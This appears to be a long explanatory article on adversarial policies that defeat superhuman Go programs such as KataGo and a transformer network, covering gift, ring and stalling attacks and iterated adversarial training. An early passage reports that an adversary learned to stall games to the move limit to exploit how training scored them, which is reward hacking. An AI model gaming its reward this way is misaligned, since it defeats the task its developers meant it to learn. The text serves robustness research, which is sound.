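To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues started from base-adv-early, the non-cyclic checkpoint of the original adversary. They fine-tuned it against the December 2023 network for 1,697 GPU-days, beginning with a victim that used 4 visits. Jumping from 4 visits to 8 sharply reduced the adversary's win rate and almost stopped progress, so they raised the number one visit at a time up to 8, then doubled it at each stage until it reached 512.

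Before it found the gift attack, the adversary was already playing very long games. The researchers had turned on the defence against early passing, which makes games longer, and some games reached the limit of 1,600 moves. After 170 GPU-days of fine-tuning, they lowered the limit to 900 moves on a full-sized board. By 475 GPU-days, the adversary had learned to extend many games to the new limit with long ko fights.

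Training normally scored such games by the board position when they stopped, so an adversary could win by stalling in a position it would have lost if play had continued. The researchers worried about this, and the long games also slowed training. They removed the incentive to stall in two steps.

| Fine-tuning so far | Reward for a game that hits the limit | Games hitting the limit |
|---|---|---|
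| Before 632 GPU-days | Depends on the final board | 59% |
| From 632 GPU-days | −1, an ordinary loss with a score of zero | 22% |
| From 836 GPU-days | −1.6 | 0% |

The first change was not enough, probably because rewards in training also depend on the score. A loss in which the opponent controls the entire board gives a reward of about −1.35, so an adversary facing a heavy loss could still do better by stalling. A reward of −1.6 is worse than any normal loss. The stalling exploited the training procedure and is not evidence of a weakness in KataGo.

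The finished adversary won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network playing at 512 visits, well above the threshold for superhuman play. Training the adversary, including its starting checkpoint, took about 6% as much compute as training the victim.

### How search defeats the attack

The adversary's win rate falls sharply once KataGo has more than 1,024 visits, but the ring-building adversary aimed at the same network still won most of its games at 4,096 visits.

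The gift adversary's search helps it beat KataGo, but it isn't the main reason for the wins. The adversary uses 600 visits to KataGo's 512, so Tseng and colleagues tested whether it was winning by searching more. They reduced its visits while leaving KataGo's at 512, and did the same for two other adversaries that had trouble with deep search. The three won between 13% and 29% of their games with no search, and between 55% and 91% with 64 visits.

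Pelrine also tried this attack by hand and found it easy only when KataGo didn't search. In his successful game, on 10 March 2024, he played White against the December 2023 network with 1 visit. He induced errors easily, but in some earlier attempts he was too far behind for a gift to change the result. In this game he first secured the left and bottom of the board, then set up three places where KataGo might offer two stones.

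KataGo offered its first gift at move 177. Pelrine declined it because accepting would have let KataGo threaten four of his stones. Such a threat can undo the attack because, once the opponent answers it, the board has two new stones and the recapture no longer repeats an earlier position. Pelrine therefore played solidly elsewhere to leave KataGo with as few threats as possible. He accepted gifts after moves 193 and 215, each of which revived a group, and KataGo resigned soon afterwards.

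Several attempts against KataGo at 256 and 512 visits failed. Pelrine could still build the right shapes and keep the rest of the board stable, but KataGo did not offer the stones. He thinks this is because the attack works only if KataGo searches the local area enough to rate the gift highly, but not enough to find out what happens next. If there are valuable moves elsewhere, KataGo will probably play one of them. If there are none, its search will predict that the opponent stays in the area and takes the stones, so it is more likely to find the danger.

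In a cyclic attack, the attacker always benefits when KataGo searches less around the ring. The attacker can also put more moves between KataGo's last chance to save the ring and the ring's capture. The gift attack, at least in the form found so far, doesn't allow this delay, because the adversary's group comes to life within a small, fixed number of moves after the gift.

The more visits KataGo uses, the more precisely the attacker has to balance the appeal of moves across the whole board. The trained adversary can query KataGo's network while it plans, which probably explains why it succeeds at 512 visits when Pelrine could not. At higher visit counts, even the adversary fails. Pelrine's account agrees with Wu's description of a short blind spot, but it rests on a few human games. Nobody has tested it by measuring where KataGo searches before it offers a gift.

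### The repair

After Wu added positions from the gift attack to KataGo's training, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network with 512 visits. This is compatible with a true win rate of up to about 2%, so the repair clearly worked against this adversary.

The training that stopped the gift attack may not have removed the underlying weakness. The same round of training also stopped the existing ring-building adversary, but not a newly trained one. Tseng and colleagues report no comparable test for the gift attack, since the only new adversary they trained against the May 2024 network started from one that already built rings. The gift attack gives more reason for optimism because the error covers only a few moves and a narrow family of shapes. But KataGo might have learned to avoid those shapes without learning when superko matters.

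### No transfer, but the same misjudgement

The gift adversary won no games against the 2022 KataGo network, even when that network used only 4 visits. It also failed completely against Tseng and colleagues' transformer network when that network used 4 visits. Taken alone, these results suggest that the weakness is specific to the newer official networks.

However, after the researchers told Wu about the attack, he found that older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from the adversary's games. He therefore thought it more likely that the adversary had become highly specialised in setting up the attack against the December 2023 network.

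The two findings are compatible because a win requires more than one thing to go right. Leaving aside wins by other means, the adversary's chance of winning is roughly

$$P(\text{win}) \approx P(\text{set-up}) \times P(\text{blunder} \mid \text{set-up})$$

In the gift attack, the set-up is a position in which a gift would decide the game, and the blunder is the victim's decision to offer it. A match measures only how often both happen. If another network captures the adversary's stones early, or builds a lead too large for a revived group to overturn, the set-up almost never occurs. The adversary then loses every game, even if the network would blunder whenever the position arose. Wu skipped the set-up by starting from positions the adversary had already produced.

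Here too, an attack's failure to transfer is poor evidence that a network lacks a weakness. An adversary trained against the 2022 network might have found another way to induce the same mistake. Successful transfer is much stronger evidence that a network has the weakness, because an adversary that plays Go this badly has few other ways to beat a strong program.

Tseng and colleagues do not say how many networks or positions Wu examined, or how large the errors were. A network that misjudges a position may still choose a safe move, especially with some search. Wu's finding also covers only KataGo networks, so it is unknown whether the transformer shares the weakness. The transformer may have learned to judge these positions better, because it trained only under rules with positional superko, whereas KataGo's training varied the rules.

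A direct test would give each network the same positions just before the gift and count how often it offers the stones under positional and situational superko. A network that correctly accounted for superko would avoid the gift under both, but its estimate of the position after the gift would depend on which version was in force.

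## Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer could repair a weakness only after somebody had found an attack and picked positions from it. Tseng and colleagues tried to automate both steps with iterated adversarial training. An adversary searches for an attack, the victim trains against it, and the cycle repeats until, ideally, no attacks are left. After nine rounds the victim beat every adversary it had trained against, but three new adversaries beat it, all by capturing rings.

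### Training on full games

The procedure began with the 2022 KataGo network and the original ring-building adversary. In each round, the researchers fine-tuned the victim against a frozen copy of the latest adversary, then fine-tuned the adversary against the new victim. They label the victims v1 to v9 and the adversaries a1 to a9. In round 3, for example, v2 trained against a2 to become v3, and a2 then trained against v3 to become a3.

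The victim played whole games against the adversary instead of starting from hand-picked positions. Learning this way takes more games, but nobody has to understand the attack or choose examples of it. Games against the adversary made up 18% of the victim's training games, compared with a few tenths of a percent for the ring positions in KataGo's official training. The other 82% were self-play games, which preserved the victim's ordinary Go skill.

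A preliminary experiment guided this choice. The researchers fine-tuned the 2022 network on ten different mixtures of self-play and adversary data. With 80% self-play data or less, the network often became much weaker against a frozen copy of itself. With 95% or more, it improved more slowly against the adversary. They settled on 90%. The victim learns from both players' moves in a self-play game but only from its own moves in a game against the adversary, so 82% of the games supply

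$$\frac{2\times 82}{2\times 82+18}\approx 90\%$$

of the data on moves.

The training made the victim slightly weaker. Tseng and colleagues estimate that v9 is 107 Elo points below the 2022 network when both use 4,096 visits. At about 5,017 points, v9 is still far stronger than any human.

### What the victims learned

Each victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against, winning more than 95% of their games with 256 visits. It lost more often with 16 visits and remained easy to beat with 4.

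The victims rarely reached a 100% win rate, even though their opponents played badly by ordinary standards. In round 1, the victim's win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days. The researchers continued training for another 47 GPU-days to try to eliminate the remaining losses, but failed. KataGo's December 2023 network, however, never lost to the original adversary, perhaps because it trained for longer or on hand-picked positions.

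Given at least 16 visits, each victim could also usually beat all the earlier adversaries, not just the latest. Tseng and colleagues attribute this partly to the training window, the pool of recent data on which the victim trains. The window started at 68 million rows, which was large enough to keep the games from every earlier round. The researchers had not planned this, and a smaller window might have caused the victim to lose its defences against old attacks as it trained on new ones.

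### How the attack changed

All nine adversaries won by capturing a ring, but the stones inside it varied considerably between them. The table lists the GPU-days used in each round and the deepest search the adversary faced during training.

| Round | Cost of defence | Cost of attack | Victim's maximum visits | Inside group or ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 | Small living group inside a ring with an eye |
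| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 | Very large inside group |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 | Smaller ring, nearer the centre, with a less regular shape |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 | Small group cut off from the adversary's territory |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 | Similar, with a larger ring |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 | Similar to round 5 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 | Usually two or three kos |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 | Usually one ko |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 | Small diamond |

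The original adversary built its inside group early and let the victim claim the territory around it. In rounds 4 to 6, the adversary instead claimed territory of its own, with the future inside group at the edge, and let the victim invade. The invading stones cut the inside group off from the rest of the adversary's position and completed the ring.

In rounds 7 and 8, the inside group contained kos. At first, the ninth adversary built an inside group with two kos and almost the same shape every time. Later in training, it replaced the kos with a ponnuki, a diamond of four stones around an empty point. The victim then surrounded the diamond with a roughly square ring. By the time of the capture, the inside group was close to the smallest possible size.

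*Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the researchers' website, describes a game in which v9 used 65,536 visits. The adversary completed its diamond in the centre on move 39, and v9 had closed the ring by move 80. The adversary then let v9 enlarge the ring while gradually surrounding it. It finished surrounding the ring on move 193, when the ring was already lost, and captured it on move 231.

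According to Tseng and colleagues, a human player who knows how to defend against one of these versions almost certainly knows how to defend against the rest. But training the Go programs on one kind of ring did not prepare them for the next, even after they had practised against several.

This is stronger evidence of poor generalisation than the results from KataGo's official training, where few games contained a ring. Here, nearly a fifth of the games were against an opponent trying to build one. A shortage of examples therefore cannot fully explain the poor generalisation, unless the network needs separate examples of each variant.

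### The ninth adversary against the final victim

The ninth adversary, a9, won 59% of its games against v9 with 4,096 visits and 42% with 65,536, though it had trained only against versions with up to 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues used a9 only as a test and did not train another victim against it. Judging by the earlier rounds, a tenth victim would probably have learned to beat it within a few dozen GPU-days.

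Training the adversary a9 took 7,337 GPU-days in total, or 26% of v9's total of 28,296. This percentage depends on an unusual way of counting, because both totals include the 6,332 GPU-days spent on the original adversary and a1 to a8. Their compute counts towards v9's total because the defence could not have produced v9 without these training opponents. Only the remaining 1,005 GPU-days of a9's total went into the attack on v9 itself.

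To exploit v9 with only those last 1,005 GPU-days of compute, an attacker would have to start from a8. A company using this defence could keep a8 and the intermediate victims private. The a9 result therefore shows that v9 has a weakness, but it is a poor estimate of how much compute an outsider would need to find one.

### The cost of finding attacks

The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days, and the nine rounds of attack took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Without a9, which served only as a test, the ratio is still about 15 to 1.

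These figures are rough because the researchers were still working out how to run the attacks. In round 4, they first trained the adversary against an intermediate version of the victim. When they switched to the finished v4 with 64 visits, the adversary won only 3% of its games. It made better progress once they lowered v4 to 4 visits and then gradually raised the number. They suspect they could have started this way and saved 420 of the round's 1,195 GPU-days. The figure for round 1 is their estimate of the 238 GPU-days a better configuration would have needed. The actual run used 703 because it was poorly configured.

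Even with generous allowances for these errors, finding attacks took much more compute than retraining the victim to stop them. The whole defence used about 1.3% as much compute as the original training of the 2022 network. A defender who wants to prepare for attacks in advance has to use almost all of the compute to find them.

Tseng and colleagues describe the search for attacks as the bottleneck of their method, which limited both the number of rounds and the quality of the later adversaries. After the fifth adversary made slow progress, they stopped expecting new adversaries to advance to victims using deep search, and planned to give each one about 250 million training steps. They were unsure whether practising against such weak opponents taught the victim anything useful. A faster way to find attacks would also help the defender, because the victim could train against many more of them.

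The same ratio looks more favourable to a defender who can respond after each attack. On average, a new attack took 568 GPU-days and the repair took 31. If a program could update itself as soon as somebody exploited it, the attacker would have to use far more compute than the defender to keep winning. But a released network does not change once downloaded, and an attacker needs only one successful attack. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the balance favours attackers.

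The table also suggests that deep-search attacks became harder to find. The first adversary reached 1,024 victim visits in 238 GPU-days, while the fifth reached only 32 in 862 GPU-days. Some of this difference comes from luck and changes in the training settings, but it agrees with the summary in *Beyond the Board*, which reports that new attacks on the defended programs take more compute than attacks on an undefended KataGo.

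### Two new adversaries

Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries to estimate how v9 would fare against an outsider. Both trained against v9 without using any of the intermediate victims.

The first atari-adversary gets its name from leaving many of its stones in atari. It started from the same early, non-cyclic checkpoint of the original adversary that the gift adversary did. Its curriculum began with v9 at 1 visit and doubled the visits until they reached 512. Its training, including that of the starting checkpoint, took 1,401 GPU-days, or about 5% of the total for v9.

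The other, stall-adversary, started from the finished original adversary. It trained against v9 for another 211 GPU-days, less than 1% of v9's total, with 8 to 512 visits.

| Adversary | Win rate against v9, 512 visits | Win rate against v9, 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|
| atari-adversary | 81% | 4% |
| stall-adversary | 91% | 5% |

Both adversaries beat v9 at a superhuman setting, but neither worked well when v9 searched more. By comparison, the original adversary had won 97% of its games against the undefended 2022 network at 4,096 visits. Iterated training therefore gave v9 real protection against attacks that an outsider could find with this much compute, as long as v9 used enough search.

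The defence gave v9 little protection at lower visit counts. Atari-adversary won more than 60% of its games against v9 with 256 visits after 500 GPU-days of training. The original adversary, which had passed through the same early checkpoint, took longer to learn to beat the undefended network with the same number of visits. These results do not prove that the defence made v9 easier to exploit, because each comes from one training run and the researchers had changed some of the settings.

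Atari-adversary is also informative because it started from an early checkpoint whose strategy was non-cyclic. Each of the nine iterated adversaries inherited a ring-building strategy from its predecessor, so training put little pressure on them to find another kind of attack. The gift adversary had developed a non-cyclic attack from the same early checkpoint, but atari-adversary developed a ring attack when trained against v9.

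### The bamboo-joint blunder

Atari-adversary leads the victim to build its ring with bamboo joints. A bamboo joint consists of two parallel pairs of stones with two empty points between them:

```
O . O
O . O
```

If Black plays one of the empty points, White plays the other, so Black cannot separate the pairs. Bamboo joints are common in ordinary games and usually strong. But White has to fill one of its own liberties to complete the connection, which can be fatal if the group has few left.

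The invented position below shows the blunder. The adversary is Black (X) and the victim is White (O). The outer black stones belong to safe groups. Black has just played D7 and threatens to cut the joint at the top of the ring with D6.

```
8   X X X X X X X
7   X O O X O O X
6   X O O . O O X
5   X O O X O O X
4   X O X . X O X
3   X O O O O O X
2   X X X X X X X
    A B C D E F G
```

White's stones have two liberties, at D6 and D4. Playing D6, the natural answer, completes the joint but leaves the ring with only one liberty, and Black captures all twenty white stones by playing D4.

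White should play D4 instead. This captures the black stones at C4 and E4, which were both in atari, and leaves White with an eye at each of those points. Black can then cut at D6, but the cut achieves nothing. White's stones form a ring, so the two sides are still connected along row 3, and the group has two eyes.

*Iterated adversarial training* describes a game in which v9 played White with 512 visits. v9 formed its first bamboo joint on move 24 and two more on moves 28 and 52. By move 102 it had a large ring, and the adversary spent more than a hundred moves surrounding it. At move 217 the adversary threatened to split the joints. White connected at moves 218 and 220, using up a liberty each time. At move 222 White could have escaped by capturing one of the many black stones in atari, but it made the same kind of mistake again, and the adversary captured the whole ring on move 223.

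A reader in the discussion of *Beyond the Board* suggested that the atari attack, like the gift attack, might push the collapse too far into the future for the network to foresee. That does not fit the end of this game, where the capture came one move after the decisive mistake. Surprisingly, the search still missed it with 512 visits. As with other rings, the network may have given the capturing move such a low probability that the search spent its visits on other replies. This would also explain why the attack nearly always fails at 4,096 visits, since the search only has to try the capture to find the problem.

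The blunder closely resembles one that KataGo often made against the original adversary before that adversary settled on rings. Atari-adversary started from a checkpoint from that period and kept much of its style. Its attack may therefore exploit both a misjudgement of rings and a tendency to connect when a large group is short of liberties. This could be tested by opening the ring in positions like move 222 without changing its liberties, as researchers did for the original attack. If v9 still made the connecting move, the blunder would not depend on the ring.

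### The stalling attack

Stall-adversary passes for its first few moves. In one sample game, it did not place a stone until move 9. When the adversary plays Black, v9 could pass in reply and win at once through komi, because the board would be empty. A default KataGo setting that discourages early passes prevents this. With the setting off, the attack no longer works when the adversary plays Black. Tseng and colleagues think that training with the setting off would have produced another ring attack.

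It is unclear what the passes achieve. KataGo's network receives only the last five moves as history, so by the middle of the game it has no direct record of the passes. *Iterated adversarial training* offers two possible explanations. An opening with so few black stones may lead to positions that were rare in v9's training. The passes may also suit the adversary's later play, in which it builds long groups on the second line. These groups leave the centre to the victim, giving it room to build a ring. They also leave many moves near the edge that are worth a few points each and may distract the victim at the critical moment.

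The sample game fits the second explanation. The adversary completed its inside group on move 63 and began surrounding the ring in earnest on move 105. Over about the next eighty moves, v9 often played on the left side while the adversary strengthened the encirclement. At move 232, v9 could still have saved the ring by attacking a black group in the lower right. It played at the top instead, and the adversary filled another liberty. After that v9 could not save the ring, which the adversary captured on move 341.

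Both the inside group and the ring resemble those of the original adversary, which v9 had learned to beat in the first round, so this attack does not seem to depend on a new shape. The victim may have learned to recognise how the original adversary's games usually develop without learning to judge the ring itself. The passes and the long edge groups would then make the game unfamiliar enough for the old weakness to reappear. No experiment has separated the effects of these features, but the result suggests that a successful adversary need not use a new kind of ring.

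### Adversaries that got stuck

Some victims from the middle rounds looked much more robust than v9. The adversaries of rounds 5, 6 and 8 had poor win rates against their own victims when those victims used 16 visits or more. If the researchers had stopped after one of those rounds, they might have concluded that the defence was working.

The ninth adversary beat every victim from v1 to v9, even when they used 4,096 visits. Three of these victims, v5, v6 and v8, had seemed robust only because their own adversaries had failed to find a way to exploit a weakness they already had.

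Tseng and colleagues suggest that a successful attack on these victims may have taken more training to find, which would be a kind of robustness. In support of this, the ninth adversary's win rate rose faster during training than those of the fifth, sixth and eighth. But the researchers find it equally plausible that these three adversaries got stuck. An adversary may keep refining a somewhat successful strategy even if small improvements can never turn it into a strong attack. The outcome then depends on which strategy it happens to find first, a problem known as path dependence.

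Several training runs show how hard it is to tell when an adversary is stuck:

- The researchers planned to stop the seventh adversary at 200 million steps, but its win rate began to rise noticeably faster at about 190 million, so they let it continue.
- The original adversary's success against deep search had also come abruptly, after a long period of little progress.
- One experimental adversary started with the weights of the 2022 KataGo network itself. It played far better Go than the others at the outset, yet its win rate against that network stayed flat for 50 million steps.
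- Atari-adversary stopped improving before it could win at 8,192 visits, although a9 proves that an attack on the same victim works at 65,536.

The researchers also asked why some adversaries succeed against deep search while others, trained against similar numbers of visits, do not. The table below compares the six adversaries they trained with the official KataGo networks or v9 as opponents. The compute figures include the compute used to train each adversary's starting point.

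| Adversary | Starting point | Total GPU-days | Result against its own victim with deep search |
|---|---|---|---|
| a9 | a8 | 7,337 | 59% at 4,096 visits |
| continuous-adversary | may23-adversary | 4,476 | 65% at 4,096 visits |
| big-adversary | may23-adversary | 3,671 | 75% at 4,096 visits |
| stall-adversary | Original adversary | 2,434 | 5% at 4,096 visits |
| gift-adversary | Early checkpoint | 1,865 | Falls sharply above 1,024 visits |
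| atari-adversary | Early checkpoint | 1,401 | 4% at 4,096 visits |

The three successful adversaries used the most compute. They were also the only ones that started from adversaries already trained against at least one defended victim. The other three may have needed longer training or a similar starting point, but six runs are too few to separate these explanations. The original adversary used less compute than stall-adversary and still succeeded against deep search, so compute alone cannot be decisive, though the original adversary's victim had no defence against rings.

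Tseng and colleagues had expected stall-adversary to do better than atari-adversary. They thought atari-adversary might have failed against deep search because it started from a checkpoint that had never worked against deep search. Stall-adversary started from the original adversary, which had worked against it, but this did not help.

A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a program has no weakness left. Suppose a researcher believes with probability *f* that an attack exists, and that a training run would miss it with probability *m*. After one failed run, the probability that the attack exists is

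$$\frac{fm}{fm+(1-f)}$$

In at least three of the nine rounds, the adversary missed an attack that existed, so we can set the miss rate *m* to one third. If the researcher was initially 90% sure that an attack existed, one failure to find it lowers this to 75%. Both of the new adversaries also missed the deep-search attack on v9, so the miss rate for an outsider may be much higher. If *m* is 80%, a failure lowers the probability only from 90% to about 88%.

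Two adversaries that start from the same checkpoint and follow a similar curriculum are likely to get stuck in similar places. Their failures are therefore not independent, and the second adds less evidence than the first.

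## Cyclic attacks on other engines and on a transformer network

The repaired networks were all versions of KataGo, but the weakness isn't unique to KataGo, because people have also beaten other superhuman Go engines with the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues then trained a network without KataGo's convolutional layers, and it also misjudged rings.

### Other Go engines

Wang and colleagues tested the original adversary, without further training, against two engines it had never faced. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, an open-source engine, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, the Facebook program they had used to estimate KataGo's rating.

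These rates are low, but they are far too high for a weak player who wins by ordinary means. On the Elo scale, a player who wins 3.5% of games is below the opponent by about

$$400\log_{10}\frac{0.965}{0.035}\approx 576\text{ points}$$

ELF OpenGo had won 20 straight games against top professionals, so an ordinary player within 576 points of it would be very strong. But the adversary ranked as a beginner on KGS, so its few wins almost certainly come from an error that these engines share with KataGo.

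People have used the strategy by hand against more engines.

| Engine | Original adversary, not retrained | Reported success by hand | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | 6.1% | Yes, including a win against 100,000 visits | Wang and colleagues |
| ELF OpenGo | 3.5% | Yes | Wang and colleagues |
| Sai | – | Yes | Wang and colleagues |
| FineArt | – | Yes | Wang and colleagues |
| Golaxy | – | Probably by hand | Tseng and colleagues |

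One of the researchers won the game against Leela Zero with 100,000 visits, and other players have since beaten all of the first four engines. The evidence for Golaxy is weaker. Tseng and colleagues list it among the engines on which the attack works, as does *Vision transformer*, a page on the researchers' website, but neither source gives a win rate or identifies who played the games.

These reports show that each engine has the weakness, but not how often a person can exploit it. The best measured rate for a human player, 14 wins in 15 games, was against a KataGo bot on KGS.

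### Why people do better than the adversary

The adversary uses KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, and these predictions are often wrong against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. The opponent may not enclose the inside group where predicted, or it may save the ring by accident with a move that KataGo would not have played.

A moderate drop in how accurately the adversary predicts replies can turn a nearly certain win into a rare one. Suppose an attack works only if the adversary correctly predicts 20 replies in a row. If it predicts each reply with 99.8% accuracy, the attack works about 96% of the time. At 87% accuracy, it works about 6% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real attacks can survive some wrong predictions.

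A person doesn't depend on such predictions and can adapt to an unexpected move, but the adversary plays ordinary Go poorly and has few other ways to win when its plan fails. Its low win rate therefore reflects how well its predictions transfer to the other engine, as well as how badly that engine judges rings.

Transfer is uneven even between KataGo networks that are both vulnerable to cyclic attacks. The ninth adversary from iterated training, a9, won 36% of its games against the December 2023 network with 4,096 visits, although a9 had never trained against that network. But continuous-adversary, which had trained to beat the December line of networks, won only 5% of its games against v9, the victim that a9 had trained on.

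### A Go network without convolutions

Like KataGo, the open-source engines on the list use convolutional networks and learned by AlphaZero-style self-play. Tseng and colleagues think the same is probably true of the two closed-source engines, FineArt and Golaxy. David Wu theorized that the network relays liberty counts from point to point and counts some of them twice in a ring, which suggested that the convolutional design caused the weakness.

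To test this, Tseng and colleagues kept the self-play but replaced the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, a design from image recognition that divides a picture into small patches and lets each patch receive information directly from all the others.

The network takes the same inputs as KataGo. Each point on the board has 22 yes-or-no features, such as whether it holds a stone and of which colour. Another 19 numbers describe the game as a whole, including its rules, and the network attaches a copy of them to every point. It pads the 19 by 19 board to 20 by 20 and divides it into 100 patches of 2 by 2 points. It then turns each patch into a list of 384 numbers and passes all the patches through 16 layers.

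In each layer, patch *i* assigns every patch *j* a weight

$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d)}$$

Here *q_i* and *k_j* are vectors that the network computes from the two patches, and *d* is their length. Patch *i* then receives an average of the information from all patches, using these weights, so a patch on one side of a ring can receive information from the far side in a single layer. Each layer does this six times in parallel with different vectors. The final layers, which produce the move probabilities and the win estimate, are the same as KataGo's.

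The network learned only from games between transformers, whereas most earlier Go transformers had learned from games played by people or convolutional networks and could have copied their mistakes. Tseng and colleagues began with a 4-layer network because it could generate games quickly, then moved to 8 layers and finally 16. Each larger network first trained on games from the smaller ones, then generated its own. The researchers did not have KataGo's collection of custom starting positions, so the transformer had no special practice with rings.

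They estimate that an efficient training run would have taken 563 GPU-days, about 2.6% of their estimate for the 2022 KataGo network. The actual run took 1,247 GPU-days because its calculations used more numerical precision than necessary.

### Strength of the transformer

In matches against KataGo networks, the transformer with 32,768 visits rated 1,125 Elo points above the 2022 network without search. That network's rating was earlier estimated at 2738, which puts the transformer at an estimated 3863, just below the highest human rating on record in May 2024 (3877). With 65,536 visits, the transformer's estimated rating rises to 3974.

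The researchers also tested the transformer against people. On KGS it played 1,000 ranked games and reached ninth place, ahead of several KataGo bots. It then beat Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, by 12 points and split two games with Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional. It used 65,536 visits in all of these games, but it ran 64 search threads in parallel, which lowers its estimated rating to about 3848.

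Li won his first game by playing the Flying Dagger, a difficult corner opening that KataGo had learned to handle only after its developer added practice positions. The transformer misplayed the opening and never caught up. It won the rematch after Li agreed to avoid that opening. The loss resembles the ring problem in that two networks with different designs had trouble with the same opening when ordinary self-play was their only training in it.

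Three games against professionals are too few to establish a rating, and the two against Li were fast, with five minutes per player before overtime. The evidence that the transformer is superhuman with 65,536 visits comes mainly from its matches against other programs. But it is clearly a very strong player, so general weakness at Go cannot explain its losses to the adversary.

### The attack on the transformer

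With no extra training, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned it, starting with a victim that used one visit and doubling the visits until they reached 2,048. The resulting ViT-adversary won 78% of its games when the transformer used 65,536 visits, 32 times the maximum used in training.

The fine-tuning took an estimated 409 GPU-days, again assuming an efficient setup, and the adversary's whole training took 2,632, more than four times the compute used to train the transformer. The attack is therefore good evidence that the transformer has the weakness, but not that an attacker could find it from scratch with little compute. Someone who already had the original adversary would need less compute than it took to train the transformer.

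ViT-adversary usually builds a small inside group and leaves very little open space on the board. *Vision transformer* describes one game in which the adversary claimed the centre at move 17 and finished its inside group by move 49. The transformer did not close its ring around this group until move 248. Meanwhile, the adversary surrounded the ring from outside.

At move 255, the transformer captured the inside group, which would have saved its ring against most versions of the attack. But the adversary played back into the empty space and built a second inside group. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save its ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335. The original adversary sometimes re-entered a captured area in the same way. A defender therefore has to make sure the ring is safe after the capture, for instance by making two eyes in the space.

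Kellin Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand while it used 65,536 visits and 64 search threads. He found this easier than his attacks on KataGo's December 2023 network. Playing White, he outlined a square inside group by move 56 and then surrounded the ring. He was careful to give his outer groups plenty of liberties, so the transformer could not escape later by capturing one of them and had to detect the danger early. He began to fill the ring's liberties around move 176. The ring was lost after move 208, and the transformer resigned at move 244.

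### One stone on an 11 by 11 board

These games show that the transformer loses rings, but its decisions elsewhere on the board also affect the results. To isolate the error, Tseng and colleagues constructed two positions on an 11 by 11 board. Black is winning in both, but the first has a closed ring, and in the second they swapped one stone to break the ring. They evaluated each position ten times with 512 visits and took the average.

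| Position | Visits | White's estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Closed ring | 512 | 79.9% |
| Broken ring | 512 | 1.7% |
| Closed ring | 2,048 | 6.5% |

An accurate estimate would be close to zero in both positions. Under the measure of prediction loss used for KataGo's lost games, the loss is −ln(1 − 0.799), or 1.60, for the closed ring and 0.017 for the broken one. Changing one stone reduces the loss by a factor of about 94. With 2,048 visits, the loss for the closed ring falls to 0.067, so a moderate amount of search corrects most of this error.

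The result closely matches the earlier comparisons of open and closed rings in KataGo. The transformer can evaluate the fight correctly when the ring is broken, so it handles most of what the position requires. As with KataGo, the researchers built the example by hand, so one pair of positions cannot show how often the network makes this mistake.

Small boards also help test whether the transformer had too few layers. An 11 by 11 board has only 36 patches, and each of the network's 16 layers connects all of them. If the transformer merely needed more layers to gather information from a large area, it should have done better on small boards. But at 512 visits, the adversary still beat it on boards as small as 13 by 13. KataGo's 2022 network was vulnerable down to 12 by 12, so the transformer had little or no advantage.

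Tseng and colleagues conclude that a few more layers would probably not solve the problem, although they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would. The results on small boards show that distance is not the main difficulty, but a network might still need many steps of calculation to judge even a small ring correctly.

### A control network and vulnerability during training

The transformer has a different architecture from KataGo's official networks and also had much less training. For a closer comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a small, 10-block convolutional network with the same training settings as the transformer. Training took 121 GPU-days. The resulting network was about as strong as the 8-layer transformer, with a fifth as many parameters.

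ViT-adversary was also highly effective against the control network, which it had never faced in training, so its strategy doesn't depend on a flaw specific to transformers. This result is less surprising given that ViT-adversary was fine-tuned from the original adversary, which had trained against KataGo's convolutional networks.

The researchers also played both adversaries against versions of the two networks saved at different stages of training. The networks became vulnerable early and showed no sign of recovering with further training. When the researchers switched to a larger transformer, its random starting weights briefly lowered the adversaries' win rates, but these soon rose again as the new network learned from the old games. Overall, vulnerability increased with playing strength.

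This could mean that a network judges rings worse as it improves at the rest of the game. It could also be because the adversaries had trained against strong opponents. A weak network may answer their moves differently, and so fail to build the ring or save it by accident. An early KataGo network had seemed resistant for a similar reason, since it made unnecessary defensive moves. Having the network evaluate the same set of open and closed rings at each stage of training would show whether its judgement gets worse. The games do show that getting stronger through self-play did not remove the weakness.

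The convolutional control became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that transformers may be slightly more robust at a given strength. This advantage is uncertain because the original adversary had trained against convolutional networks and may have been better prepared for the control's replies.

### A hybrid network

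In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a larger benefit from changing the network's design. (This Wu is not KataGo's developer.) Their network, ResTNet, combines convolutional and transformer blocks. It starts with convolutions that process local shapes, then adds a transformer block after every two further convolutional blocks. The transformer blocks treat each point as a separate unit instead of grouping points into patches.

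The order of the blocks affects playing strength. In tests on a 9 by 9 board against four older KataGo networks, a purely convolutional network won 54.6% of its games, a purely transformer network won 39.9%, and the best hybrid won 60.8%. Local processing therefore seems valuable in Go, even if some judgements require information from the whole board.

For the ring test, Ju and colleagues used two 10-block networks. One was entirely convolutional, and the other replaced three of the blocks with transformer blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong human players on the Tygem server, not from self-play.

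The test used positions from 24 games between the original adversary and KataGo, each with a ring already on the board. Each network took over from KataGo and played against the adversary 30 times from each position.

| Network | Games lost to the attack | Mean squared error on rings |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 70.44% | 2.58 |
| ResTNet | 23.91% | 1.07 |

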